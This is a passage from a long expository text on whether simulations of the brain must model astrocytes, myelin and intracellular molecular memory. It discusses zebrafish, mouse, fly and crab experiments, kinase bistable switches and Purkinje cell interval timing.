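Much of what glia do is maintenance. Astrocytes remove used neurotransmitter and excess potassium from around synapses and supply neurons with fuel, while microglia clear debris and remove some synapses. Claims about computation mostly concern astrocytes, because they contact so many synapses. *Astrocytes, Noradrenaline, α1-Adrenoreceptors, and Neuromodulation* reports that up to 90% of synapses in mouse cortex have an astrocyte branch beside them. According to Quanta Magazine's *Once Thought To Support Neurons, Astrocytes Turn Out To Be in Charge* (2026),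 one human astrocyte can reach 2 million synapses.

Textbooks long stated that glia outnumber neurons ten to one. *Appropriate Scaffold Selection for CNS Tissue Engineering* attributes the figure to people applying counts from some areas of the cortex to the whole brain. In 2009 Frederico Azevedo, Suzana Herculano-Houzel and colleagues dissolved human brains into a suspension of cell nuclei, stained the nuclei that came from neurons and counted samples. They estimated that the brain has about 86 billion neurons and 85 billion other cells. Some of the other cells belong to blood vessels, so there are probably slightly fewer glia than neurons. Christopher von Bartheld, Jami Bahney and Herculano-Houzel reviewed 150 years of cell counting in 2016 and concluded that the original data had supported a ratio of about one to one, with 40 to 130 billion glia.

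The old ten-to-one figure still appears in recent work. *From Stress to Substance Use Disorders*, a review from December 2025, puts astrocytes alone at ten for every neuron. The newer counts are also uncertain. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, argues that the number of neurons could be anywhere from 61 to 99 billion, but even the lowest number would give only about 1.4 other cells per neuron.

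The ratio varies a lot within the brain. In the 2009 count, the cerebellum had about four neurons for every non-neuronal cell, while the regions outside the cortex and cerebellum had about eleven non-neuronal cells for every neuron. *Stereological estimation of total cell numbers* reports that about three quarters of the glia in the neocortex are oligodendrocytes. Only 5 to 8 billion are astrocytes, out of an average of 28 billion glia in women and 39 billion in men. At the 1.4 glia per cortical neuron given in *Human astrocytes*, that makes roughly one astrocyte for every four neurons.

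Neuron size explains differences between species in the ratio of glia to neurons better than intelligence does. Across the mammals that Herculano-Houzel's group compared in *All brains are made of this* (2014), average neuron mass accounted for about 90% of the variation in the ratio, and doubling that mass went with about 1.9 times as many glia per neuron. This is what one would expect if larger neurons need more upkeep. Some researchers have instead taken the number of glia as a sign of their role in intelligence. The ratio is 0.18 in the worm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons and 56 glia, and 0.4 in rat cortex, and it seems to be highest in humans. But *Human astrocytes* also notes that glia make up an especially large share of the brain in elephants and whales.

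### How an astrocyte responds to neurons

The best-studied signal in astrocytes, which don't fire spikes, is a rise in calcium inside the cell. Quanta Magazine reports that in 1989 Steve Finkbeiner, then a graduate student in Stephen Smith's laboratory at Yale, added glutamate to a dish of astrocytes and saw waves of calcium pass from one cell to the next.

The response starts when a chemical from a neuron binds to a receptor on the astrocyte. The chemical may be glutamate from a nearby synapse, or noradrenaline (norepinephrine), which neurons in the brainstem release across much of the brain when something startles an animal. In the most familiar pathway, the receptor switches on a protein called Gq, which leads the cell to make a small messenger molecule, IP3. IP3 opens channels in the cell's internal calcium stores. Calcium rises over seconds, in a single fine branch or throughout the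 cell, and can stay high for tens of seconds.

The astrocyte then changes the chemical surroundings of the synapse. It can release signalling chemicals, called gliotransmitters. One is ATP, which enzymes outside the cell convert to adenosine, and adenosine makes many axons release less neurotransmitter. Another is D-serine, which helps open the NMDA receptors behind dendritic spikes. The astrocyte can also take up glutamate or potassium at a different rate, or supply neurons with more lactate as fuel.

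These processes are about a thousand times slower than a spike. An astrocyte that needs seconds to respond can't affect whether a neuron fires in the next few milliseconds, though it can change how the neuron responds for the next minute.

### Insulation and timing

Oligodendrocytes affect computation more simply, by changing how fast spikes travel. Their insulation, myelin, covers an axon except at small gaps where the sodium channels are concentrated. Little current escapes between the gaps, so the voltage at the next gap rises sooner and the spike travels faster. At 5 metres per second, a spike takes 20 ms to travel 10 centimetres. If thinner myelin slows it by 10%, it arrives about 2 ms later. That delay could change the response of a dendrite that depends on several inputs arriving within milliseconds of one another.

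Myelin also changes with experience. In 2014 Ian McKenzie and colleagues genetically blocked the production of new oligodendrocytes in adult mice. The mice ran normally but were worse at learning to run on a wheel with unevenly spaced rungs. A faithful simulation of learning may therefore need to change conduction delays as well as synaptic strengths. It can use one adjustable delay per connection, without modelling oligodendrocytes.

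### Fish that give up

The clearest evidence that glia carry information of their own comes from an experiment on zebrafish larvae, published in 2019 by Yu Mu, Misha Ahrens and colleagues at Janelia Research Campus. They held each larva in place and showed it a moving pattern that encouraged it to swim. At first the pattern shifted with every swimming attempt, as if the fish were making progress. When the researchers turned this feedback off, the fish swam harder, then gave up after some tens of seconds and stayed passive for about as long.

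A microscope recorded calcium across the brain throughout. Noradrenaline neurons in the hindbrain fired when an attempt failed. Calcium in the radial astrocytes, the fish's counterpart of mammalian astrocytes, rose as failures accumulated, until the fish stopped swimming. Mu's group then destroyed astrocytes with a laser, which cut the time spent passive by about half. Quanta Magazine therefore overstates the result when it reports that these fish never stopped swimming. When the group instead made astrocytes overactive, the fish were passive for more than half the time, whereas normal fish rarely paused, according to Janelia's *Frustrated Fish Give Up Thanks to Glia, Not Just Neurons*.

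The noradrenaline neurons signal each failure, and calcium in the glia keeps a running total. A neuron-only model built from the fish's complete connectome would lack that total unless the modeller added something to store it. Neurons may store part of it, since the fish that lost astrocytes still gave up some of the time.

Chen, Duque and colleagues (2025), in *Norepinephrine changes behavioral state through astroglial purinergic signaling*, worked out how the astrocytes make the fish stop swimming. They first blocked the α1 receptor, through which noradrenaline raises astrocyte calcium. The fish still swam harder when their efforts failed, but they gave up much less than untreated fish. Blocking the β noradrenaline receptor instead weakened the burst of effort. So noradrenaline starts a quick excitation and a delayed inhibition, and only the inhibition seems to need astrocyte calcium.

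Fluorescent sensors showed ATP rising around the astrocytes shortly after their calcium rose. ATP also rose when the researchers activated astrocytes directly while a drug silenced the neurons. Blocking ATP receptors did not prevent the fish from giving up, but they gave up less when the researchers blocked an enzyme that converts ATP to adenosine. Adenosine excites a group of hindbrain neurons that suppress swimming.

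Drugs can act on neurons as well as glia, so Chen and colleagues also bred fish with a calcium pump only in their astrocytes. The pump reduced the rise in calcium and the release of ATP, and it shortened the passive periods. Otherwise, the fish behaved like their normal siblings.

### The same pathway in mice and flies

*Science* published the fish study in May 2025 together with two others. In one of them, Lefton, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Norepinephrine Signals Through Astrocytes To Modulate Synapses*, examined slices of mouse hippocampus, where noradrenaline weakens excitatory synapses. Neuroscientists had assumed for decades that it does this by binding to neurons. Lefton and colleagues removed or blocked each step of the pathway in turn:

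| Step removed or blocked | Effect of noradrenaline on the synapses |
|---|---|
| α1A receptor, in neurons only | unchanged |
| α1A receptor, in astrocytes only | none |
| Astrocyte calcium response, reduced by 75% | about a fifth of normal |
| Enzyme that makes adenosine | none |
| Adenosine A1 receptors | none |

A genetic test found that the deletion had removed only 46% of the intact receptor gene from the targeted neurons, so some receptors may have survived. However, the loss in targeted astrocytes was only 37%, and the effect of noradrenaline disappeared completely when astrocytes were targeted. The result covers one kind of synapse in brain slices and doesn't show how much noradrenaline and other neuromodulators do by acting directly on neurons elsewhere.

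In *Adrenergic signaling gates astrocyte responsiveness to neurotransmitters and control of neuronal activity*, Guttenplan, Maxwell and colleagues (2024) silenced the neurons in fruit fly larvae and found that the astrocytes did not respond to dopamine, glutamate, acetylcholine or GABA. About three minutes after exposure to tyramine, which plays a similar role in flies to noradrenaline in mammals, the astrocytes responded to all four. Noradrenaline had a milder effect on cultured rat astrocytes, making them respond to a dose of dopamine that had previously been too low.

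This switch also affected behaviour. When a larva ends up on its back, it has to coordinate its muscles to turn over. Larvae whose astrocytes lacked one dopamine receptor crawled normally but took longer to turn over.

Calcium could not explain the switch. Guttenplan and colleagues used an artificial channel to produce a calcium rise as large as the one from tyramine, but the astrocytes still did not respond to the other transmitters. For dopamine, the switch depended on how many receptors stayed on the cell's surface. A model that tracked only the calcium in these astrocytes would therefore leave out part of what determines how they respond next.

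### Astrocytes and particular memories

A running total of failures is a single number. Astrocytes would hold far more information if they helped store particular memories, and it would matter which astrocyte did what. Neuroscientists think a memory depends on a particular group of neurons, its engram, which is active during learning and again during recall. *Astrocyte-Mediated Plasticity*, a review from December 2025, reports that activating astrocytes in the hippocampus during learning improves memory. Such experiments don't show whether individual astrocytes have different roles.

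In 2024, Michael Williamson and colleagues gave mice foot shocks in a particular chamber and genetically labelled the hippocampal astrocytes in which the experience switched on the gene *Fos*, a common marker of recent activity. When they later used a drug to reactivate the labelled astrocytes while the mice were somewhere harmless, the mice froze as if they remembered the shock. When the researchers deleted the gene for the protein NFIA from the labelled astrocytes, the mice recalled the shock poorly but could still recall other events.

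These experiments show that a specific set of astrocytes can affect a specific memory, but not that the memory is stored in them. The labelled astrocytes were close to the engram neurons, so activating them may simply have excited the neurons that held the memory. Removing NFIA could have deprived those neurons of something they needed.

Dewa and colleagues surveyed astrocytes across the whole brain in *The astrocytic ensemble acts as a multiday trace to stabilize memory* (2025). They labelled the cells in some mice just after the shocks and in others after the mice returned to the chamber a day later, then counted labelled astrocytes in 677 brain regions. They found more after recall than after the shocks. Dewa's group proposed that the first experience leaves some astrocytes more sensitive to noradrenaline for days. If the animal recalls the event in that period, noradrenaline and activity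 in nearby engram neurons together switch on *Fos* in these astrocytes, which then help to stabilise the memory. Bakr and Salama (2026), in *Beyond neurons*, describe this as part of the reason some memories last while others fade. On this account, astrocytes hold information about which memories to keep, but the content of those memories could still be entirely in the neurons.

In an older experiment, published in 2013, Xiaoning Han and colleagues tested whether human glia could improve a mouse's learning. They transplanted human glial progenitors, cells that can develop into glia, into newborn mice, and large human astrocytes spread through the animals' forebrains. As adults, these mice had synapses that strengthened more readily, learned faster to fear a tone that preceded a shock, and made fewer errors in a maze. Mice that received mouse progenitors didn't improve, so the transplant itself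 was not the cause.

The transplanted cells may have done something quite simple, although people sometimes cite the study as evidence that human intelligence depends on human astrocytes. Han's group linked the effect to TNFα, a signalling molecule that increases the number of AMPA receptors at synapses. If that was the main cause, a modeller could represent it by making synapses strengthen faster.

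### The dispute over gliotransmission

For years there was serious doubt about whether astrocytes normally signal to neurons by releasing transmitters, a process called gliotransmission. Todd Fiacco and Ken McCarthy argued in 2018 that they do not. Much of the evidence for gliotransmission came from experiments that artificially raised calcium inside astrocytes, for instance with a flash of light that releases trapped calcium. Fiacco and McCarthy argued that this may trigger events that never happen in a healthy brain.

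More natural stimulation often had no effect. Beginning with McCarthy's laboratory, researchers gave mouse astrocytes a receptor that no chemical in the brain activates, then activated it with a drug. Calcium rose in the astrocytes, but nearby excitatory synapses did not change. In mice without IP3R2, the channel through which astrocytes release most of their stored calcium, synaptic transmission in the hippocampus looked normal, and the mice showed little behavioural deficit. If astrocyte calcium were essential to the brain's computing, its loss should have done more harm.

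Iaroslav Savtchouk and Andrea Volterra replied the same year. They pointed out that mice without IP3R2 still have calcium signals in the fine branches of their astrocytes, which are next to synapses. Activating a foreign receptor throughout a cell is also unnatural, and two calcium rises of similar size can have different effects. For example, *Volume transmission signalling via astrocytes* reports that in cells with the same foreign receptor, releasing IP3 with light increased glutamate signals in nearby neurons, although activating the receptor had not. Savtchouk and Volterra also argued that astrocytes differ between brain regions, so a negative result in one region doesn't rule out a positive result in another.

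Later findings have supported parts of both positions. António Pinto-Duarte and colleagues reported in 2019 that mice without IP3R2 do have a deficit in memories several weeks old, which a short test would miss. In 2023 Volterra's group found that only a specialised minority of astrocytes releases glutamate, which could explain why laboratories got different answers. It also means that most astrocytes may not release glutamate.

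The review *Potential and Realized Impact of Astroglia Ca2+ Dynamics on Circuit Function* (2021) said that convincing evidence would require researchers to record astrocyte calcium in an awake, behaving animal, reduce it by a genetic change in astrocytes alone, and then find a change in the animal's circuits or behaviour. The fish experiments of Chen and colleagues come close to that standard, and they involve noradrenaline that the fish's own neurons release. There is now strong evidence that astrocytes respond to noradrenaline by releasing ATP, which becomes adenosine and changes neural activity.

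The evidence that astrocytes exchange fast signals with individual synapses is much weaker. Chen and colleagues describe the behavioural importance of astrocyte ATP as controversial in many other settings. Ditte Lovatt and colleagues, whom they cite, concluded in 2012 that the adenosine that restrains excitatory activity came from neurons rather than astrocytes.

### Could astrocytes add memory capacity?

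*Neuron-Astrocyte Associative Memory* (Kozachkov, Slotine and Krotov, 2023; final version 2025) makes the most ambitious claim about what astrocytes compute. In its theory, an astrocyte can store memories in the way calcium or another molecule moves between its branches. The theory builds on associative memory, in which a network restores a whole stored pattern from a damaged or partial version. In the classic design, the Hopfield network, each pair of neurons has one connection strength, and the number of patterns the network can store grows in proportion to the number of neurons, $N$.

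The new model puts an astrocyte branch at every synapse. With $p_{ij}$ standing for the calcium in the branch at the synapse between neurons $i$ and $j$, and leaving out a constant background input, the equation is

$$\tau_p\frac{dp_{ij}}{dt} = -\gamma p_{ij} + \sum_{k,l} T_{ijkl}\,\psi(p_{kl}) + \kappa(s_{ij})$$

The first term on the right is a leak. The last is the effect of the synapse's own state $s_{ij}$, and the sum is the influence of all the astrocyte's other branches. The function $\psi$ converts their calcium into a signal, and $T_{ijkl}$ sets how strongly the branch at synapse $kl$ affects the one at synapse $ij$. The branch in turn changes the strength of its synapse. To store $K$ patterns, the modellers multiply together the values that four neurons have in a pattern and add up the results over all the patterns. With $v_i(m)$ as the value of neuron $i$ in pattern $m$, this gives

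$$T_{ijkl} = \sum_{m=1}^{K} v_i(m)\,v_j(m)\,v_k(m)\,v_l(m)$$

Once the synapses and astrocyte have settled, their variables drop out of the equations. What remains describes the neurons alone, with activity $x_i$ and firing rate $\phi_i$:

$$\tau_n\frac{dx_i}{dt} = -x_i + \sum_{j,k,l}T_{ijkl}\,\phi_j\phi_k\phi_l$$

Each term of the sum contains the product of three other neurons' firing rates, rather than just one as in a Hopfield network, so the astrocyte in effect creates synapses that join four neurons. The number of patterns that networks with such interactions can store grows as $N^3$. The model has about $N^2$ units, counting neurons, synapses and astrocyte branches, so its capacity per unit grows in proportion to $N$. In an earlier neuron-only design with similar interactions, capacity per unit stays constant.

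The astrocyte model stores more per neuron than a Hopfield network, but about the same amount per adjustable number. A network of 1,000 neurons that all connect to one another has a million synapses, about as many as one astrocyte can contact. Ignoring constant factors, a Hopfield network of this size stores 1,000 patterns of 1,000 bits each, or a million bits in a million connection strengths. The astrocyte model stores a billion patterns, or a trillion bits, but $T$ has $1{,}000^4$ entries, which is also a trillion. Both therefore store about one bit per adjustable number. The astrocyte model has a larger memory because it has a million times as many adjustable numbers, all of which have to fit inside one astrocyte.

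Nobody has shown that an astrocyte has anything like this internal wiring. Every branch would need a separately adjustable link to each of the other million. Ordinary diffusion wouldn't provide these links, because it mostly couples nearby branches. Kozachkov and colleagues calculate that storing $K$ patterns takes about $K/N$ links per branch, so if each branch affects only a fixed number of others, capacity grows no faster than in a Hopfield network.

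Speed is another difficulty. A network with slower parts settles into the same patterns but takes longer to reach them. People often recall a face or a word in under a second, and astrocyte calcium usually takes longer than that to rise.

So far, only small computer demonstrations support the theory. In one, the model stored 25 small images, and Kozachkov and colleagues show it retrieving four of them. In another, they trained it to fill in pictures with about 40% of the pixels hidden. They propose a biological test: stop calcium from spreading inside astrocytes and see whether recall gets much worse. If it did, that would fit the theory but not confirm it, because the treatment would also disrupt everything else that astrocyte calcium does.

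### How much of an astrocyte would a simulation need?

Marc Freeman, who led the fly study, told Quanta Magazine that the firing of neurons can change dramatically with no change in their connections. He is right that a connectome alone can't predict this. But a simulation might capture it with very little extra detail. In the fish, for example, a modeller could represent the glial calcium $A$ in a whole region with one equation:

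$$\tau\frac{dA}{dt} = -A + k\,r(t)$$

Here $r$ is the rate of failed swimming attempts and $k$ is a constant, and the fish stops when $A$ crosses a threshold. The equation has the same form as the one for a LIF neuron, but with a longer time constant. If $\tau$ is 20 seconds and the threshold is three quarters of the level $A$ would eventually reach, the fish gives up after 28 seconds, as the LIF neuron in the earlier example fired after 28 milliseconds. Chen and colleagues observe that noradrenaline activates astrocytes over a wide area almost in unison, which suggests that a single variable per region might work reasonably well.

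They also give reasons why it might not. Regions may differ in how sensitive their astrocytes are to noradrenaline, how quickly they convert ATP to adenosine and how many adenosine receptors their neurons have. A modeller could handle that with different constants for each region. The fly results are harder to average out, because Guttenplan and colleagues suggest that an astrocyte might switch its responses on and off for some of the synapses in its territory and not for others. They have not yet shown this in a living animal.

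The memory experiments are the best evidence for modelling astrocytes individually. If a particular set of astrocytes determines whether a mouse keeps a particular memory, a model that averages them across a region would lose that information, and a simulated copy of the mouse might forget things the real mouse would remember. This would matter less if the goal were only a system that learns well, since any rule that protects important memories could replace the astrocytes.

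Modelling every astrocyte would take little computation if each needed only a few slowly changing variables, but far more if every contact between an astrocyte and a synapse needed its own variables.

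## Do molecules inside and between neurons store or compute anything that electrical models miss?

Noradrenaline, which acts through astrocytes to make a fish give up, is one of hundreds of chemicals that affect neurons from outside. Inside each neuron, thousands of kinds of protein change one another's state in long chains of reactions. Electrical models leave out almost all of this chemistry. Some critics think the models therefore miss a large part of the brain's computing, and a few think they miss the memories themselves.

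### Thagard's argument

In *How Molecules Matter to Mental Computation*, Thagard (2002) expected the next improvement in models of the mind to come from adding chemistry to neural networks. He argued that neural networks had already explained aspects of thought that rule-based programs do not, and that networks of spiking neurons explain aspects that networks modelling only firing rates do not. He also gave reasons to do with processing, connections and timing.

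A typical cell contains about a billion protein molecules of some 10,000 kinds, and their reactions let a neuron process signals in more ways than adding up voltages. Chemicals also connect cells that no synapse joins. A hormone can reach the brain from a distant gland, and nitric oxide, a gas that some neurons release, spreads to many neighbours at once. The fastest synapses pass on a signal in microseconds and slow ones act over seconds, while the effects of neuropeptides, short chains of amino acids that many neurons release, can last for hours or days.

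Thagard concedes that little direct evidence ties problem solving to particular chemicals, so he argues indirectly, from their effects on emotion. Drugs that act on serotonin, dopamine or GABA change people's moods, and moods change how people remember, categorise and decide. He cites Antonio Damasio's patients, whose brain damage cut links between the cortex and the amygdala, a region important for emotion. They kept their verbal and mathematical abilities but made very poor decisions.

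This is a good case that chemistry contributes to thinking, but it doesn't show that a simulation needs the chemistry in detail. Caffeine, for example, blocks adenosine receptors across the brain, and a modeller might represent much of its effect by raising one number that sets how excitable neurons are. Thagard compares models to maps, which need different amounts of detail for different purposes, and says he isn't arguing that models of the mind must be molecular. He also expected computers to become highly intelligent in special areas by other means, as in chess. But his objection to Kurzweil's and Moravec's forecasts is more demanding, because there he counts every protein as a processor.

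### Proteins as circuit elements

Some proteins behave like parts of a circuit. Bray (1995), in *Protein molecules as computational elements in living cells*, argued that the main function of many proteins is to transfer and process information. Cells often switch a protein on or off by phosphorylation, in which enzymes called kinases attach a phosphate group to it. Enzymes called phosphatases remove the group. A protein that becomes active only when two different kinases have each phosphorylated it works roughly like an AND gate, and one that either kinase can activate works like an OR gate.

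Bray's best example is a bacterium that finds food without any neurons. When food molecules bind to receptors in its membrane, they change the activity of a kinase called CheA, which passes phosphates to a second protein, CheY. CheY then drifts to the motor that turns the bacterium's tail and changes the motor's direction. This takes less than a tenth of a second. Over several seconds, other enzymes add or remove up to four methyl groups on each receptor, which cancels the effect of any steady concentration of food. The bacterium therefore responds to whether food is becoming more or less plentiful, and the methyl groups act as a memory of the past few seconds.

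So a circuit of proteins can control behaviour, though this one does something quite simple. A modeller could reproduce the behaviour with one fast variable and one slow one. Bray himself calls it debatable whether biologists should think of proteins as logic elements, since many proteins build structures, produce movement or digest other molecules. He also counts ion channels among the proteins that compute, and a Hodgkin–Huxley model already includes those.

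Thagard also cites Marcelo Magnasco's 1997 proof that chemical reactions can in principle carry out any computation that a digital computer can. The proof does not show what neurons use chemistry for. Idealised billiard balls can also carry out any such computation, but this does not show that the balls in an ordinary game are doing so.

### How a kinase can hold one bit

Memory is a more likely role for a neuron's proteins, because some can stay active after a signal ends. The best-known example is CaMKII, a kinase abundant at synapses. Strong activity at a synapse opens its NMDA receptors and lets in calcium. The calcium binds to calmodulin, a small protein that then attaches to CaMKII and pushes aside a segment that normally keeps the kinase inactive. CaMKII's subunits form a ring, and active subunits phosphorylate that segment on their neighbours, which stops it from closing again. After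 the calcium is gone, the phosphorylated subunits stay active and can phosphorylate any neighbour that a phosphatase has reset.

A simplified equation shows when such a loop can store information. Let $x$ be the share of the kinase that is active:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = s(1-x) + kx^2(1-x) - dx$$

The first term is activation by calcium, at a rate $s$. The second is activation by kinase that is already active, and it contains $x^2$ because it takes two active subunits to activate a third. The last term is deactivation by phosphatases. Once the calcium has gone, $s$ is zero, and $x$ is constant only at 0 or where $kx(1-x) = d$. If $d$ is 0.16 times $k$, the solutions to that equation are 0.2 and 0.8.

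The value 0.2 is a threshold. If a brief calcium signal activates only 15% of the kinase, the phosphatases deactivate it faster than it can activate more of itself, and $x$ falls back to 0. If the signal activates 25%, the kinase activates more of itself until $x$ reaches 0.8, where it stays. The synapse therefore stores one bit, on or off. Since $x(1-x)$ is never more than 0.25, raising $d$ above $0.25k$ removes the "on" state and resets the switch.

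Positive feedback alone would not let the kinase store a bit. If one active subunit could activate another without help, the second term would be $kx(1-x)$. The "off" state would be unstable, because even a trace of activity would grow until most of the kinase was on.

In *Emergent properties of networks of biological signaling pathways* (1999), Upinder Bhalla and Ravi Iyengar found the same behaviour in computer models with experimentally measured constants. Their switch was a loop of several enzymes, which *Bistable Switches for Synaptic Plasticity* (Ogasawara and Kawato, 2009) describes. A chain of kinases ending in MAPK activates the enzyme PLA2, which makes arachidonic acid. The acid activates the kinase PKC, which activates the MAPK chain again. In 2008, Keiko Tanaka and George Augustine tested this idea in slices of cerebellum, where certain synapses weaken for a long time after particular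 patterns of activity. Blocking either MAPK or PKC prevented the weakening, and activating either one activated the other.

The loop turned out to be a temporary store. Blocking it within about half an hour of the stimulus abolished or reversed the weakening, but blocking it later had no effect, so something else must have been maintaining the weakening by then. Ogasawara and Kawato add that a dendritic spine, the bump on a dendrite where such changes mostly happen, is about a micrometre across and holds few copies of each molecule. Random fluctuations could therefore flip a switch that looks stable in an equation like the one above.

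Nearly all these switches act by making a synapse stronger or weaker, and even the simplest network model already represents that strength with a number. A computer can store the number without simulating kinases. A simulation that learns also needs a rule for when the number changes, and molecular switches suggest that the rule should include thresholds and several timescales. In 2016 Marcus Benna and Stefano Fusi showed mathematically that if each synapse has a chain of interacting variables, some fast and some slow, the number of memories a network can keep grows almost in proportion to its number of synapses, whereas in earlier models it grew with the square root of that number. The gain could be large, and it requires only a handful of extra variables per synapse.

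### Memories that outlast their molecules

Francis Crick pointed out in 1984 that the proteins at a synapse don't last nearly as long as a memory. If a protein survives for three days on average, only about one in 22,000 of the original molecules is left after a month. John Lisman, who was working on the same problem, recalls in *Memories of John Lisman* that he doubted genes in the nucleus could control thousands of synapses separately, and realised that a group of kinases at each synapse might keep one another active.

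In the equation above, new molecules arrive inactive, so replacing old molecules has the same effect as slightly increasing $d$. The switch stays on as long as $d$ is below 0.25 times $k$, even after every original molecule has been replaced.

Neuroscientists disagree about which molecules do this in real synapses, and Lisman's candidate was CaMKII. Chen, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *CaMKII autophosphorylation is the only enzymatic event required for synaptic memory*, studied long-term potentiation (LTP), a lasting increase in synaptic strength that many neuroscientists regard as the cellular basis of memory. They made a CaMKII that was locked in its open shape and could not phosphorylate anything, yet it roughly tripled synaptic responses in slices of hippocampus. They concluded that CaMKII strengthens a synapse by binding to the NMDA receptor, and that the only reaction it must catalyze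 is its own phosphorylation, which keeps it bound. Tullis, Larsen and colleagues (2023), in *LTP induction by structural rather than enzymatic functions of CaMKII*, had already argued that LTP begins in a similar way. *LTP expression mediated by autonomous activity of GluN2B-bound CaMKII*, also from 2024, instead attributes the lasting increase to the bound enzyme's continuing activity.

Rudy (2026), in *Oligomer logic of memory molecules*, says that the case for CaMKII as the lasting store did not hold up. He favours PKMζ, another kinase, which is always active because it lacks the part that would switch it off. In 2013 two groups reported that mice without the PKMζ gene had normal LTP and memory. In 2016 Todd Sacktor's group found that a related enzyme takes over in these mice, and Morris (2016), in *Forget me not*, wrote that PKMζ may have a role in long-term memory after all.

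In 2024 Panayiotis Tsokas, Sacktor and colleagues reported how PKMζ might stay at the right synapses. It binds to KIBRA, a scaffolding protein that marks recently active synapses. Chemicals that block the binding reversed established LTP and erased memories in mice. One of them, ζ-stat, had no such effect in mice without PKMζ, so an unrelated side effect is less likely to explain the results.

A single pair of KIBRA and PKMζ would still fall apart and degrade within days. *PKMζ-KIBRA interactions, molecular turnover, and memory* (Hsieh, Cano and colleagues, 2026) proposes that several pairs join into a larger complex, which can replace its members one at a time. AlphaFold 3, an AI system that predicts protein structures, predicted that the drug ζ-stat binds exactly where one pair would join another. The researchers then trained mice to avoid part of a rotating arena, waited four weeks and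 injected ζ-stat into the hippocampus. Two days later, when the drug was gone, the control mice still avoided the area but the treated mice did not.

Rudy writes that this achieves the solution Crick outlined. That seems premature, because each group had only five mice, and the larger complexes are predicted by computer and nobody has yet seen them in a synapse. Even if Hsieh and colleagues are entirely right, the complexes preserve a memory by keeping extra AMPA receptors at particular synapses. This would explain how synaptic strength lasts, but it wouldn't show that a neuron stores anything besides synaptic strength.

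### A neuron that learns an interval

Better evidence for memory inside a cell comes from the cerebellum. If a tone regularly comes shortly before a puff of air to the eye, an animal learns to blink just before the puff. Large neurons called Purkinje cells control this blink. They normally fire 40 to 80 times a second and inhibit the cells that trigger it, so a pause in their firing lets the blink happen. About 200,000 thin axons, the parallel fibres, carry signals about the tone to each Purkinje cell, and a single climbing fibre carries signals about the puff.

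Johansson, Jirenhed and colleagues (2014), in *Memory trace and timing mechanism localized to cerebellar Purkinje cells*, bypassed most of this circuit in ferrets. They stimulated the parallel fibres directly with a steady train of pulses, then stimulated the climbing fibre after a fixed interval. After training, the pulses alone made the Purkinje cell pause at about the time the climbing fibre signal was due, even though the train carried no information about the interval. The pause remained when the researchers used a drug to block neighbouring inhibitory neurons, which suggests that those neurons did not supply the timing.

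In *Quantitative properties of the creation and activation of a cell-intrinsic duration-encoding engram*, Gallistel, Johansson and colleagues (2022) analysed recordings from these experiments trial by trial, including those from 22 cells trained with direct stimulation at intervals of 150 to 300 milliseconds. The pause began abruptly, and its start and end both came later in cells trained on longer intervals. The pause was the same whether the train of pulses lasted 20 milliseconds or several hundred, and whether the pulses came 50 or 500 times a second. The first pulse apparently starts a process inside the cell that runs to completion regardless of what follows.

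Nobody knows what that process is. Blocking one type of glutamate receptor, mGluR7, abolishes the pause, so the process probably starts at that receptor. *Encoding Temporal Features of Skilled Movements* describes one hypothesis, in which the parallel fibres set off a predictable chain of reactions and the climbing fibre selects molecular components whose speed fits the interval.

### Gallistel's case against synaptic memory

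Randy Gallistel, a psychologist at Rutgers University, sees the Purkinje cell as one example of a general problem. He argues that animals remember quantities, such as durations, and calculate with them. For instance, how quickly an animal learns that a signal predicts food depends on the ratio between two remembered intervals. To compute a ratio, the brain has to store each interval in a form it can read back as a number. Gallistel and colleagues argue that synaptic strength doesn't do this, because a stronger synapse only makes one cell more likely to excite another. Gallistel has suggested elsewhere that the numbers may be stored in molecules such as RNA, which cells already use to store sequences.

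In the standard synaptic account, the information is stored in which synapses change. *Flow of Time* describes a version in which a stimulus sets off a changing pattern of activity in the granule cells, the source of the parallel fibres, so that different cells are active at different moments. If some are active 300 milliseconds after the tone, changing their synapses onto the Purkinje cell stores a 300-millisecond interval. The network can then produce a blink at the right time, even though no single synapse represents the duration.

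Gallistel and colleagues call the cells in such theories "temporal grandmother cells", because the brain would need cells that respond to each possible duration, just as some theories need a cell that responds only to one's grandmother. Every Purkinje cell has 200,000 inputs, so this requirement seems less extravagant than the nickname makes it sound. The standard account also fits ordinary training well. In *Climbing fibers provide essential instructive signals for associative learning*, researchers trained mice with an interval of 200 or 400 milliseconds, and the timing of the learned blinks shifted to match, though a timer inside the Purkinje cell would produce the same shift.

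The direct-stimulation experiments are harder to explain with the synaptic account. One possible explanation is that the pulses also travelled backwards along the parallel fibres and set off timed activity elsewhere in the circuit. Gallistel and colleagues reply that no known pathway would carry such activity back to the Purkinje cell in the right form. Their reply is reasonable, but it depends on there being no undiscovered pathway that could. All of the experiments come from a single group at Lund University.

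In *Purkinje cells in eyeblink conditioning*, Gornov, Moulin and colleagues (2026) reviewed 74 animal studies and concluded that changes at synapses, within cells and elsewhere in the circuit all contribute to the learning. Johansson, a leading advocate of the cellular timer, co-wrote the review, so even he doesn't present the timer as the whole explanation. Only three of the 74 studies both interfered with Purkinje cells and measured their properties, which helps explain why the dispute has lasted so long.

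Gallistel's side also cites memories that survive the loss of synaptic changes. *A computational passage-of-time model of the cerebellar Purkinje cell in eyeblink conditioning* mentions work on the sea slug *Aplysia* and on mouse hippocampus. In the mouse study, which Tomás Ryan and colleagues published in 2015, a drug prevented synapses from staying strengthened after training. The mice then failed to recall a shock when returned to the place where it had happened, but they froze when the researchers activated the engram cells with light. Ryan's group concluded that the memory had survived in the pattern of connections between these cells. This is evidence against the view that memories are stored only in synaptic strength, but a connectome would still capture the connections.

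If a Purkinje cell does store an interval internally, a simulation could represent the interval as a number and the pause as a simple response. *A biochemical mechanism for time-encoding memory formation within individual synapses* (Mandwal, Orlandi and colleagues, 2021) proposes that each synapse stores its own interval, which would add one number for each of the cell's 200,000 inputs. A system that only needs to learn intervals could use any kind of timer, but copying an animal's brain would be much harder, because somebody would have to read the stored intervals from molecules that no one has identified.

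### One circuit with many rhythms

Chemical signals between cells pose a different problem for simulations because they can make the same wiring behave in different ways. Neuroscientists have studied this most thoroughly in the stomatogastric ganglion of crabs, a cluster of about 26 neurons that controls the stomach. The ganglion produces a pyloric rhythm, which filters food and repeats about once a second, and a slower gastric mill rhythm, which moves teeth inside the stomach. It keeps working in a dish, and researchers have mapped its connections cell by cell.

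That wiring diagram doesn't predict what the ganglion will do. When researchers block the nerve that supplies it with neuromodulators, the gastric mill rhythm usually stops and the pyloric rhythm slows or stops. Adding a single neuropeptide to the dish can restart a rhythm, and different peptides produce different versions of it. Some neurons switch from one rhythm to the other.

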